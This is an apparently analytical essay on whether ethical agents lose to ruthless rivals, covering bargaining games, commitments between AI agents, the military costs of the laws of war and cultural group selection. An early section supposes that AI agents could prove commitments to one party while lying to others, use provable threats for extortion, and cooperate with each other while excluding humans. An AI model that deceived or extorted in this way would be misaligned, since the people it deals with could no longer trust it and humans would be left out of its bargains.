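A would rather win, but thinks a victory for B is far better than ruin. To B, losing to A is as bad as ruin. A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruin for both. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and pressing now gives B the 60 per cent chance of winning. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

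We can solve the game by starting from B's move. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, to B, while passing is worth 1.5 and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can predict this, so A expects 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, from passing. A expects 1.8 from pressing and is certain to get 2 from surrendering, so A surrenders and B wins without pressing the button.

A loses because it minds joint destruction and B doesn't. If A valued B's victory at 0, it would press the button and win 60 per cent of the time. If instead B, like A, valued its rival's victory at 2, both would pass, because passing would be worth 2.5 to each. They would then have equal chances of winning, with no risk of joint destruction.

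Dai presented the game as a reason to doubt that good agents can copy a ruthless rival's strategy. The theorem behind the copying argument assumes that players divide a fixed total. In Dai's game, the total value is 3, 5 or 0, depending on who wins, and A can't copy a threat that it would hate to carry out. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that if people fully solved the problem of giving AI the right goals, the contest for long-run resources would be close to fixed-sum for those who care mainly about the long run. He also expected few agents to have values like the Locusts', so deals to avoid waste should be easy to reach. But as Dai pointed out, bargaining is easy in his game too, and the more careful side still loses even though nobody takes a risk or wastes anything.

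### Commitments that AI agents can verify

AI agents might be able to inspect one another far more closely than people can. In the vending machine contests, an agent could only email a promise, and its rivals could not check whether it would keep its word. If agents could read each other's code or internal states, or prove which program would make a later decision, the backer's situation could match the first row of the table above, where honest houses earn 150 and dishonest ones earn nothing.

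But a dishonest agent could use the same technology. It could bind itself to return the backer's 150, prove this commitment, earn exactly what the honest house earns, and go on lying to everyone else. The honest house would be better off than in a world where nobody could prove their commitments, but it would no longer have an advantage over its rival. General good character would still be useful in deals where the partners can't list beforehand everything that might go wrong, but it would become less useful as agents got better at writing detailed commitments.

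In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied an idealized version in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself can make cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma. But the same method can support almost any division of the payoffs, even a very unequal one, that gives each player at least what it could have secured without the other's help. Agents that can prove their promises can usually prove their threats too. Verification would therefore probably help everyone who can commit, and would probably favour the scrupulous in particular only if something stopped the others from using it for extortion.

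Parfit's point about timing also applies. A backer who inspects an AI agent on Monday learns little if its owner can replace it on Tuesday. The proof has to cover whatever system will be in charge when the commitment comes due.

### Cooperation among equals

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a December 2025 talk that competition may produce good values as well as destroy them. He pointed out that human kindness came out of harsh competition. People who band together can beat people who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and anger at those who cheat the group. He did not think that slack from competition kept such values alive, because creatures with room to drift away from what works mostly drift into oddities that nobody would value.

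Millidge expected AI agents to have even stronger reasons to cooperate because they could communicate in far more detail than speech allows, remember every past betrayal and monitor one another's thoughts. He also wrote that for cooperative values to evolve, many agents must have roughly equal power, have something to gain from one another, remember who cheated and be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would pay. In his view, rules such as "thou shalt not steal" are shortcuts for agents who can't work out the best move each time. Agents that could work it out might still cooperate without holding any such values.

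The condition of equal power excludes many weaker parties. Humans have cooperated with one another on an enormous scale while treating most other animals as food or obstacles. In discussion after the talk, Millidge accepted that cooperation among AI agents need not include humans.

Gauthier's theory has the same gap, because a constrained maximizer restrains herself only when she gains from the arrangement. Suppose a landowner can earn 10 a year by trading fairly with a village, or 12 by driving the villagers out and grazing sheep. If they can't resist and nobody else will punish her, constrained maximization gives her no reason to let them stay. If she lets them stay anyway, she loses 2 a year, and the villagers have nothing to repay her with. She can recover the loss only if someone more useful to her sees what she did and thinks better of her.

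## What the laws of war cost the armies that obey them

An army that spares civilians is often protecting people who can't fight back, while an enemy who cares nothing for them can use methods that the army has given up. Whether the army gets anything in return depends on what other people do. Residents may report where the enemy is hiding, enemy soldiers may surrender, and allies may send help.

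Four rules of the law of armed conflict limit what soldiers may do. Distinction means they may attack only fighters and military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to check their targets and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians. Humane treatment means captors may not kill, torture or humiliate prisoners, and must feed them and tend their wounds. The first three rules appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States never ratified, though it accepts the basic rules as customary law.

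| Rule | Possible cost of obeying it | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Losing the chance to terrorize the enemy's population | Fewer civilians with a reason to join the enemy |
| Proportionality | Leaving alone targets that are close to civilians | Tips from residents, support from allies |
| Precautions | Slower attacks and more danger to one's own troops | Better knowledge of the target |
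| Humane treatment | Guards, food and transport | More surrenders, better treatment of one's own prisoners |

The ban on aiming at civilians is a side constraint, because it holds however much military advantage an attack would bring. The proportionality rule is more flexible, since it lets soldiers fire when they expect to kill civilians if the target is important enough. It therefore mostly rules out attacks of modest military value.

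The philosopher Michael Walzer used a British soldier's memoir to show how precautions to protect civilians can endanger troops. Soldiers clearing a French town in the First World War had to decide whether to shout before throwing grenades into cellars. A warning would let a French family call out, but it would let a hidden German shoot first. Walzer thought the soldiers had to shout. Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, point out that the family's deaths would have mattered little to the outcome of that war, so the army gained almost nothing by taking the risk.

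Armies also issue rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may fire and can be stricter than the law. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, told his officers to limit air strikes on homes, even at some extra risk to their troops. This policy became known as courageous restraint. His reason was military, since he thought his force would lose the war if Afghans turned against it. Complaints about the "laws of war" are often about orders like his, which a government can relax without breaking any law.

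### Shelling and bombing villages

The best evidence that indiscriminate force can work comes from Chechnya. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on towns and villages between 2000 and 2005. Most came from a base whose gunners fired at random times and places to stop rebels from moving freely. The rest came from a base where soldiers often fired by accident or because they were drunk. Chance therefore largely determined which villages they hit, and Lyall matched each shelled village with a similar one that the Russians had not shelled.

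Shelled villages averaged 2.11 rebel attacks in the 90 days before a strike and 1.50 in the 90 days after it. In the matching villages, the average fell only from 2.15 to 2.05. Lyall attributed the difference of 0.51 attacks per strike, or 24 per cent, to the shelling. Attacks didn't rise in neighbouring villages, so the rebels apparently hadn't just moved there. He estimated that the strikes saved about 71 Russian soldiers and allied militiamen, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 25 to 120. The same strikes killed at least 265 people, nearly four for every soldier or militiaman saved.

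Lyall suggested that villagers may have blamed the rebels for drawing fire and pressed them to stop. He warned against extending a 90-day result to the outcome of a war. He also couldn't compare shelling with an effort to win people over, because Russia didn't make one.

Bombing had the opposite effect in Vietnam. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) used American officers' ratings of who controlled more than 10,000 hamlets in the second half of 1969. Among hamlets that the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, fully controlled in July, 74 per cent of those that American aircraft bombed in September were still fully under Viet Cong control in December, compared with 51 per cent of those not bombed that month.

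American aircraft bombed Viet Cong strongholds most, and these may have been harder to win back even without the bombing. Kocher and his co-authors tried to correct for this by using control in July and August to predict the September bombing. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, doubted that the correction works, because earlier control is a sign of insurgent strength. They used the way the US military processed its data to make a better comparison.

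A computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5 and printed it rounded to the nearest whole number. Planners used the rounded score to help choose targets. A hamlet with a score of 2.49 was given a 2 and one with 2.51 a 3, so aircraft were more likely to bomb the first, although the two were almost equally secure. Dell and Querubin estimated that the average amount of bombing, compared with none, made a village 27 percentage points more likely to have a Viet Cong guerrilla squad (on average, 38 per cent had one) and its local government 25 points less likely to collect taxes. The loss of security then lowered the hamlet's next score, which made further bombing more likely.

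Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two American commands. The Army relied on overwhelming firepower, while the Marines stationed soldiers in villages and ran development projects. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and people there thought better of the Americans. Other differences between the two services may explain part of this.

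The insurgents' organization may explain some of the contrast with Chechnya. Chechen rebels mostly fought in village groups, which their neighbours could influence. Kocher and colleagues note that the Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and strong outside support, so a frightened village was less able to make them leave. The studies also measured different things. A fall in attacks can mean that insurgents are losing, or that they control a village so completely that they have nobody left to attack there.

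Neither result shows that an army loses nothing by obeying the law. Kocher and colleagues explain the failure of bombing by distinguishing selective violence, which targets people for what they have done as individuals, from indiscriminate violence, which targets everyone in a place. Selective violence gives people a reason to stay out of the insurgency, while bombs that hit supporters and bystanders alike do not. But shooting suspected collaborators without trial is selective and also illegal, so a ruthless army that had learned from Vietnam could stop the bombing and continue the executions.

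### What civilians can tell an army

Residents of a war zone often know who planted a bomb or where insurgents are sleeping. Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, examined whether killing civilians affects how people use this knowledge. They compared civilian deaths and insurgent attacks week by week in Iraq's 104 districts from 2004 to early 2009. Attacks on the American-led Coalition rose after its forces killed civilians, and fell after insurgents did. In Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, attacks did not fall after insurgents killed civilians.

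Consistent with this explanation, *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* used declassified records from Iraq and found that people gave the Coalition less information after government forces had accidentally killed civilians, and more after insurgents had. Felter and Shapiro estimated that a typical Coalition-caused incident reduced tips in a province by about 1.6 in the following week and led to about two extra attacks in the average district over the next two weeks.

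These figures give a rough idea of when restraint helps an army. If an air strike has a one-in-four chance of causing a typical incident, it adds about half an attack on average, so calling it off reduces attacks if the strike would have prevented fewer than that. But if the strike would have killed a bomb-maker who was about to carry out five attacks, an army that holds back because a family lives next door gives up a real military gain.

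The military consequences of killing civilians also varied between wars. In April 2010 an advisory team in Afghanistan found that attacks rose for fourteen weeks after the NATO-led force killed civilians. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) also found a lasting rise in Afghanistan but no similar reaction in Iraq. The Iraqi reaction may have been too brief for that paper's method to detect. An early version of Condra and Shapiro's Iraq study (2010) reported that it lasted less than four weeks.

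### What restraint costs in soldiers' lives

Courageous restraint changed how the force in Afghanistan fought. Felter and Shapiro report that it killed or wounded about 0.04 civilians per combat incident before McChrystal's directive and 0.02 afterwards. Insurgents killed or wounded about 0.15 civilians per incident throughout the period.

Many soldiers thought this improvement put them in greater danger. In one case, an Army Ranger platoon came under fire from a thick-walled building, and one of its men was seriously wounded. The platoon asked for a missile from a supporting helicopter, but its superiors refused and told it to withdraw. The policy could also protect soldiers. In January 2010 a crowd in Helmand province threw rocks and bricks at a group of Marines, injuring several, because of a false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran. The Marines didn't shoot. Over the next few months,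 their battalion was among the most successful in the country at finding roadside bombs, largely because local people told the Marines where the bombs were.

War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* is one of the few attempts to measure the net effect on troops. It reports that the troop death rate in ground engagements was 7 per cent lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first directive on civilian harm, while civilian deaths caused by the force had fallen by 69 per cent by 2012. This is evidence that the rules did not cause a large, lasting increase in troop deaths, but they could have caused a smaller one that was hidden by better armour, medical care or tactics. The comparison also leaves out 2009 and 2010, when complaints about the rules were loudest. In July 2010 General David Petraeus, who succeeded McChrystal, gave protecting troops the same weight as protecting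 civilians and barred subordinates from adding their own restrictions.

Restraint can also harm civilians if it lets the enemy keep fighting. Felter and Shapiro think this probably contributed to a rise in total civilian deaths in the year after the directive. On their figures, the two sides together caused 0.19 civilian casualties per combat incident before the directive and 0.17 after it. If the directive had led to 12 per cent more combat incidents, the increase would have cancelled that drop and left civilians as a whole no safer.

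General Stephen Townsend made a version of this argument in 2017, when he led the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. According to Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019), he defended heavy bombing by saying that the best way to end the suffering was to win quickly. The argument depends on how much time heavier fire saves, which commanders can rarely find out.

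### Prisoners and reciprocity

Treating prisoners well can help an army even in a conventional war, because every soldier who surrenders is one it doesn't have to fight. A surrounded soldier compares his chances of surviving the battle with his chances of surviving captivity. About 3.3 million of the 5.7 million Soviet soldiers whom Germany captured in the Second World War died, compared with fewer than one in twenty of its British and American prisoners. A soldier who thinks he has a 60 per cent chance of surviving the battle is safer surrendering if his captor keeps 95 per cent of prisoners alive, but not if it keeps only 42 per cent alive, as Germany did with Soviet soldiers.

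In 1941 the German high command ordered troops to shoot captured Soviet political officers. Hitler suspended the order in 1942 after German commanders complained that it made Soviet units resist harder. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued in *Democracies at War* (2002) that soldiers surrender more readily to democracies because they expect better treatment. This effect is hard to measure because armies that take many prisoners are usually winning, and soldiers often surrender to the winning side anyway. Soldiers also have to believe in advance that they will be treated well, just as the backer had to believe the trading house's promise. Ukraine runs a hotline through which Russian soldiers can arrange to surrender, and promises them treatment under the Geneva Conventions.

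An army that treats prisoners well may also protect its own captured soldiers. James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) examined compliance in twentieth-century wars and found that each side's conduct tended to follow the other's, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Compliance was best for chemical and biological weapons and worst for the treatment of civilians. A likely reason is that a government can usually control its poison gas, but a single soldier can kill a civilian without orders, and the enemy may not be able to tell whether the soldier was acting on orders.

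An army loses less by obeying a rule when its enemy obeys it too, but the law limits what the army can do to make the enemy comply. The Geneva Conventions forbid reprisals against prisoners, so a law-abiding army can't threaten to mistreat captives if the enemy does. It has to rely on other punishments, such as trials after the war, which a government that expects to win has little reason to fear. If the enemy kills its prisoners regardless, treating captives humanely can still encourage enemy soldiers to surrender, but it won't save the army's own captured soldiers.

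### When governments turn on civilians

Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco studied how treaties affected civilian deaths in every war between states from 1900 to 2003. They reported in 2006 that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed no fewer civilians than countries that hadn't. The circumstances of the war mattered more. States killed more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition, when they fought guerrillas and when they wanted to conquer territory.

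Alexander Downes reached a similar view in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008). He argued that governments attack civilians when they grow desperate to win a long and costly war, or when they want to seize land and remove the people who live there. Democracies did so too. Britain, for example, won the Boer War after burning farms and holding Boer families in camps, where more than 20,000 women and children died. Downes thought brutality against guerrillas was most likely to work when the population and territory were small and the guerrillas had no outside supplies.

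If governments turn to atrocities when they are in trouble, comparing the records of brutal and restrained armies can mislead. Brutal armies may lose more often because they were already losing when they turned to atrocities, even if the atrocities delayed defeat, while armies that are winning comfortably can show restraint without risking defeat. The studies of Chechnya and Vietnam avoid much of this problem by comparing similar villages within one war, but they provide less evidence about who wins the war.

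The data may also be biased. *Strategic Reporting* models a government that decides how much of its own illegitimate violence to disclose. The more support the government would lose because of this violence, the more reason it has to hide it. Official records may therefore make killing civilians look less damaging to the government than it is, especially where the damage is severe.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

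The United States recently reversed part of its policy of restraint. In 2022 the Defense Department launched the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which called for closer planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, months before the war with Iran. Current and former national security staff told Allam that the administration had also let lower-ranking officers authorize lethal force and broadened the categories of people and places they could target. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the department also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

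Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made "lethality" a top priority. In September 2025 he told an audience of generals and admirals that he would "untie the hands of our warfighters" and end overbearing rules of engagement. His case rests partly on his own service. In *The War on Warriors* (2024), he recalled telling his platoon in Iraq to disregard a military lawyer's advice that they couldn't fire at a man with a grenade launcher until the man pointed it at them. The story shows how a strict rule could get a soldier killed, but not how often this has happened or how many attacks the rule prevented.

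Many people in the armed forces disagreed with the cuts to the civilian-protection programme. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the department gutted the programme, and that the reaction may lead to its partial restoration. Members of Congress warned that the cuts endangered American troops and might break the law, according to *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (Rose, 2026).

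The Pentagon count reported in CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) leaves out deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Even a complete count couldn't show whether looser rules had helped American forces win, or how many of the deaths the old programme would have prevented. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar operations under the old and new rules, including American casualties and the attacks that followed.

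Any effect on alliances would probably take longer to appear. Human Rights First's *The Strategic Benefits of Minimizing Civilian Harm in Counterterrorism Strikes* argues that killing civilians makes allies less willing to help. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that a multinational group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 without an American delegation, although the United States had co-founded the effort. The other members' decision to meet anyway suggests that they care about protecting civilians, but not that they would withhold troops, bases or intelligence over it.

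### Wars for survival

Some officers want to relax restrictions further to prepare for a war against another great power. According to an article in War on the Rocks, they argue that policies stricter than the law will make soldiers hesitate, lead to more deaths and weaken American forces when they most need to win. The article itself argues that large battles in crowded cities make civilian protection more important. These arguments could both be right, since one is about winning and the other is about how many civilians would die.

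The evidence from counterinsurgency is of little use in judging such a war. An army that faces tanks across a front line depends much less on tips from residents, so one of the main benefits of restraint in Iraq and Afghanistan would shrink. Surrenders, reciprocity and allies would matter more, but researchers have measured these benefits least well. Wars for survival are also rare, and they differ in so many ways that comparing winners and losers can't isolate the effect of obeying the law.

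Even a small disadvantage could matter in a decisive battle. Suppose that obeying the law makes an army 1 per cent weaker than an otherwise equal enemy. In the contest model used earlier, with m set to 20, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 45 per cent. No study of restraint is nearly precise enough to detect a 1 per cent difference in fighting strength. Lyall's estimate of how many soldiers shelling saved, for example, could be off by more than half in either direction.

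Lawyers and philosophers have hesitated over whether the rules should hold when defeat would mean destruction. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said it could not definitively conclude whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake. Walzer thought that a "supreme emergency" could excuse attacks on civilians, and that Britain faced one when it began bombing German cities and had no other way to strike back at Hitler. He thought the excuse had expired well before the war ended. Britain kept bombing, and most of the German civilians killed in the raids died after the danger of a British defeat had passed.

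## How competition between groups can spread costly norms

A soldier who holds his position runs a greater risk than one who flees, but an army whose soldiers hold their positions will usually beat one whose soldiers flee. Charles Darwin argued in 1871 that, for this reason, a tribe with many brave, loyal and sympathetic members would defeat most other tribes. If he was right, a value can spread even if it leaves its holders worse off than others in their group year after year, because groups where it is common do better than groups where it isn't.

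The modern version of this idea is cultural group selection, in which norms spread because the groups that have them grow, absorb their rivals or attract imitators. A norm is a rule of conduct that group members follow and expect one another to follow.

### Honest towns and dishonest towns

Suppose the towns of Easton and Weston each have 100 merchants, and 80 are honest in Easton but only 20 in Weston. Every merchant earns a basic 10 a year. Honesty costs a merchant 1 a year in lost profit, but it brings her town 3 in extra trade, because buyers prefer markets where they expect fair dealing. The town's merchants share that extra trade equally.

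| Town | Honest merchant earns | Dishonest merchant earns | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easton | 11.4 | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| Weston | 9.6 | 10.6 | 10.4 |

Cheats earn 1 more than honest merchants in both towns. But most honest merchants live in the richer town, so they earn slightly more on average across the two towns (11.04 against 10.96). Suppose each merchant trains apprentices in proportion to her earnings, and the apprentices copy her honesty or cheating. The honest share of all merchants then rises from 50 to 50.2 per cent, even though the honest share within each town falls, from 80 to 78.6 per cent in Easton and from 20 to 18.5 per cent in Weston.

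This gain can't last unless something keeps the towns different. Cheats are gaining ground inside both towns and would eventually take over both. Conformity slows them if apprentices copy whatever most people around them do. Punishment can stop them altogether. If Easton fines cheats 2 a year, honesty becomes the more profitable choice there. But punishment can stabilize almost any norm, including a bad one, so Weston's merchants might instead drive out anyone who exposes a cheat. Competition between the towns then helps determine which norm spreads.

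Easton's norm can spread in several ways. Easton may grow faster and found new towns, or conquer Weston and impose its rules. Weston's leaders may copy Easton's market laws, or Weston's merchants may move to Easton and adopt the local customs. Only conquest requires violence, and imitation can spread the norm much faster than the disappearance of unsuccessful towns would.

This is different from individuals copying successful individuals. A Weston merchant who imitates the richest trader on her street will probably imitate a cheat. If she became honest on her own, she would lose 1 and get back only 0.03, her share of the extra trade. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, make the same point about herders. Someone whose neighbours steal livestock from everyone except relatives can't get the benefits of a wider ban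 on theft if he alone obeys it. He has to move to a group that already has the ban, or most of his own group has to adopt it together.

Biologists have long doubted that group selection has much effect on genetic evolution, because migration soon makes neighbouring groups genetically similar. But a migrant's children can grow up speaking the local language and following the local rules, so groups can stay culturally different even when many people move between them.

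### How large the benefit has to be

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that shows when a costly trait will spread. Let c be the yearly cost of a norm to each person who follows it, and b the total benefit each follower brings to her group, which all the members share equally. Let p be the share of people who follow the norm. If people pass their behaviour on in proportion to their payoffs, Price's equation gives

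average payoff × change in p = (b − c)V_B − cV_W

Here V_B is the variation in behaviour between groups and V_W is the variation within them. The first term is positive if b exceeds c, because groups with more followers then have higher average payoffs. The second is negative because followers earn c less than other members of their own group. Rearranging the right-hand side gives bV_B − c(V_B + V_W). If F is the share of all variation that lies between groups, or V_B/(V_B + V_W), the norm spreads when

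b/c > 1/F

In the example, V_B is 0.09 and V_W is 0.16, so F is 0.36 and the benefit has to be more than 2.8 times the cost. Honesty meets this condition because its benefit is 3 times its cost. If the benefit were only twice the cost, the honest share would fall from 50 to 49.3 per cent.

In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated F for neighbouring nations, using survey answers about values to measure cultural differences. Khan's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* reports their thresholds as 14.15 for culture and 311.5 for genes. These are thresholds for the group's net gain divided by the cost, (b − c)/c, so the thresholds for b/c are 1 higher. A cultural norm that costs its follower 1 must therefore bring her group more than about 15, and a genetic trait with the same cost must bring more than about 312.

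| Groups compared | Share of variation between groups (F) | Benefit needed for each 1 of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Genes in neighbouring nations | 0.003 | 312 |
| Culture in neighbouring nations | 0.066 | 15 |
| Norms of clans and territorial sections in northern Kenya | 0.002 to 0.058 | 17 to 500 |
| Norms of ethnic groups in northern Kenya | 0.087 to 0.215 | 5 to 11 |

The Kenyan figures, from Handley and Mathew, suggest that competition between ethnic groups could support norms that competition between clans could not, because clans within an ethnic group have much the same norms. But ethnic groups don't always differ so much. Within a typical country, ethnicity accounts for only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers to questions about values, which would put the threshold between 50 and 100.

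The contrast with genes depends partly on how much groups differed genetically in the distant past. The economist Samuel Bowles used a genetic F of 0.076 for ancestral hunter-gatherers, which would lower the genetic threshold to about 13. Bell and his co-authors doubted that neighbouring groups had ever differed that much, but acknowledged that small ancient populations might have differed more than modern nations do.

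The condition also assumes that each additional follower adds the same cost and the same benefit, however many others there are. *Why cultural distance can promote* (Beheim and Bell, 2024) examines payoffs that depend on how common a behaviour is. When people benefit from doing the same thing, as in choosing a side of the road, large differences between groups can slow the spread of the better convention, because some groups keep the other one. Large differences can also hold back specialization, in which a sailmaker gains from living among harpooners rather than other sailmakers. A high F therefore favours costly sacrifice, but not necessarily every norm that helps a group.

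### Clans in New Guinea and herders in Kenya

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, estimated how quickly this process works from records of clan extinctions in New Guinea. The median extinction rate was 16.7 per cent per generation, with a range of 1.6 to 31.3 per cent. A clan typically died out when it lost a war and its survivors went to live with relatives elsewhere. At the median rate, fewer than 3 per cent of clans would last 500 years. Soltis et al. estimated that a norm that helped groups could spread to most groups in a region in 500 to 1,000 years.

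This is slow compared with most changes in trade or technology, and even that pace is possible only if the losing clans had different norms from the winners. The complexity scientist Peter Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, pointed out that clans often fought others that shared their language and culture. New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages, a sign that whole cultures rarely died out, even though about 35 per cent of men among the Mae Enga, a highland people, died in war. In *Counterproductive Way of War*, Turchin explained that people in rugged country can retreat where enemies can't easily follow. War there can kill many people over centuries and still do little to replace one culture with another.

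In northern Kenya, Handley and Mathew tested a different prediction, that people should be more willing to help strangers from culturally similar groups. They asked 759 herders from nine clans of the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana peoples about 49 norms. Nearly all of them also judged 16 stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing cattle. The stranger came from the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group.

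People approved of cooperation less often when the groups' norms differed more. Raising F, the measure of this difference, from 0.05 to 0.15 almost halved the predicted chance that someone would endorse helping. Differences in norms about raiding predicted approval best, as one would expect if war had shaped the norms. Among the Turkana, a man who shows cowardice on a raid can expect his age-mates to beat and fine him.

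These results fit cultural group selection, but they don't show that groups with cooperative norms displaced other groups. Any theory in which people favour their own ethnic group predicts much the same pattern. Norms also differed more between groups that lived farther apart (a correlation of 0.93), so the effects of culture and distance are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew replied that distance had no significant effect once they took culture into account, and that raiding norms were less closely tied to distance. The stories also measured what people approved of, which may not be what they would do.

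The Rendille were an exception. They endorsed helping Samburu strangers more often than helping members of another Rendille clan, although their norms were closer to those of other Rendille. They are few in number and depend on friendly relations with the stronger Samburu, and Handley and Mathew thought elders might have devised the norm deliberately. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* gives a non-human example of cultural difference without hostility, in which neighbouring bonobo groups prefer to hunt different prey but tolerate one another.

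### Firms and laboratory groups

In 2018, Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele published evidence from modern workplaces that people trusted others more if they worked in industries where firms faced more competition. Trust also rose when competition increased in the state where people lived, and when they moved to a more competitive industry. In a laboratory experiment, placing people in groups that faced more competition also raised trust. Handley and Mathew called this study the most direct support for the theory so far.

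It is strong evidence that competition between groups can make people more cooperative, but weaker evidence that selection is the reason. If a worker's trust rises when she changes industry, she may simply be adjusting to a workplace where everyone's job depends on the team, which can happen without any uncooperative firm failing.

Other laboratory experiments have the same difficulty. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* describes a game in which players could contribute to a shared fund or keep their money. Contributions rose sharply when groups competed, even though the experimenters formed new groups every round. The groups didn't last long enough to develop norms or die out, so the players must have been responding to the rewards. Such rewards may still help costly norms survive, because they reduce what members of the winning group lose by contributing. Rebers and Koopmans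 (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that when their group faced a rival, people were also more willing to punish those who didn't contribute, but no more likely to punish those who did.

### War and the growth of states

Turchin and three colleagues modelled the rise of large states in 2013. They divided a map of Africa, Europe and Asia into small communities that fought their neighbours. Communities could acquire costly institutions that helped large societies stay together, and victors could impose these institutions on the people they conquered. Chariots and cavalry made war more intense as they spread, while mountains protected defenders. The researchers then compared where large states arose in the simulation with where they existed between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE.

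The model accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in where and when large states appeared. A version without the spread of military technology accounted for only 16 per cent. In 2020 Thomas Currie, Turchin and colleagues tested the idea statistically and found that large societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and in places nearer the Eurasian steppe, the home of mounted warfare. Large societies were no more common on land with greater potential for farming.

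War may well have favoured larger and better-organized societies, but these studies provide little evidence about which values made the difference. Turchin's model assumed that the useful institutions were costly and did not measure them in real societies. Taxation, conscription and an efficient bureaucracy could all help a state to expand without making its people any kinder or more honest. Distance from the steppe is also a rough measure of war, since goods, horses and ideas crossed the steppe as well as armies.

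### Moralizing gods

Some researchers think religion helped large societies cooperate. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* describes the "Big Gods" hypothesis, which holds that people cooperated more in cultures that believed in powerful gods who cared about morality. Such cultures could then have grown at the expense of others. Belief in a god who sees everything would be especially useful in a large society, where cheats can often go unrecognized by other people.

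In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues tested whether belief in moralizing gods came before large societies. They used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence, to follow 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years. The belief seemed to appear only after societies had become complex, usually once they had about a million people. If so, it could not have caused the earlier growth, though it might have helped to hold large societies together.

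Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that 61 per cent of the entries on moralizing gods were missing, mostly for smaller societies. Whitehouse's team had counted these gaps as evidence that people didn't believe in such gods. When Beheim's team used only the known entries, or standard methods for filling in missing ones, the order reversed and moralizing gods came first. Whitehouse's team retracted its paper in 2021.

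Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues revised the Seshat data and, in a later paper, again concluded that moralizing religion had not driven the growth of complex societies. They found that war, supported by farming and herding, had encouraged both. In a separate study of Austronesian cultures, published in 2015, Joseph Watts and colleagues found that belief in supernatural punishment for a broad range of offences tended to come before political complexity, but belief in a moralizing high god did not.

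The order in which moralizing religion and large societies appeared is hard to establish because the test depends most on the beliefs of small societies without writing, which left few records of what they believed. If the later Seshat result is right, competition between groups would still have an important role. War would have helped to spread moralizing religion, but the religion would not be the reason some societies grew.

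### Whether groups are really what competition selects

The psychologist Steven Pinker criticized the whole approach in a 2012 essay, *The False Allure of Group Selection*. He argued that groups don't copy themselves as genes do, so describing conquests and changing customs as natural selection adds little to ordinary history. He also thought many apparent sacrifices for a group come from rewards, deception or force. Joseph Henrich replied in *Too Late* that models of cultural evolution and group selection had already proved useful.

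Groups can differ in their norms and winners can spread theirs, whatever the process is called, so Pinker's first objection does not change the arithmetic. His second objection matters more for the survival of values. A Turkana warrior who fears a beating may fight as hard as one who loves his people. Competition between groups can therefore preserve a practice even as the conviction behind it disappears, as long as punishment enforces it.

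In 2016 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a defence of cultural group selection along with comments from critics. Robert Ross and Quentin Atkinson argued that norms often change gradually across a region, so two distant villages may have a high F even if there is no boundary between them and there are no distinct groups to compete. Manvir Singh, Luke Glowacki and Richard Wrangham suggested that self-interested people create rules by bargaining and coercion, with no need for selection between groups.

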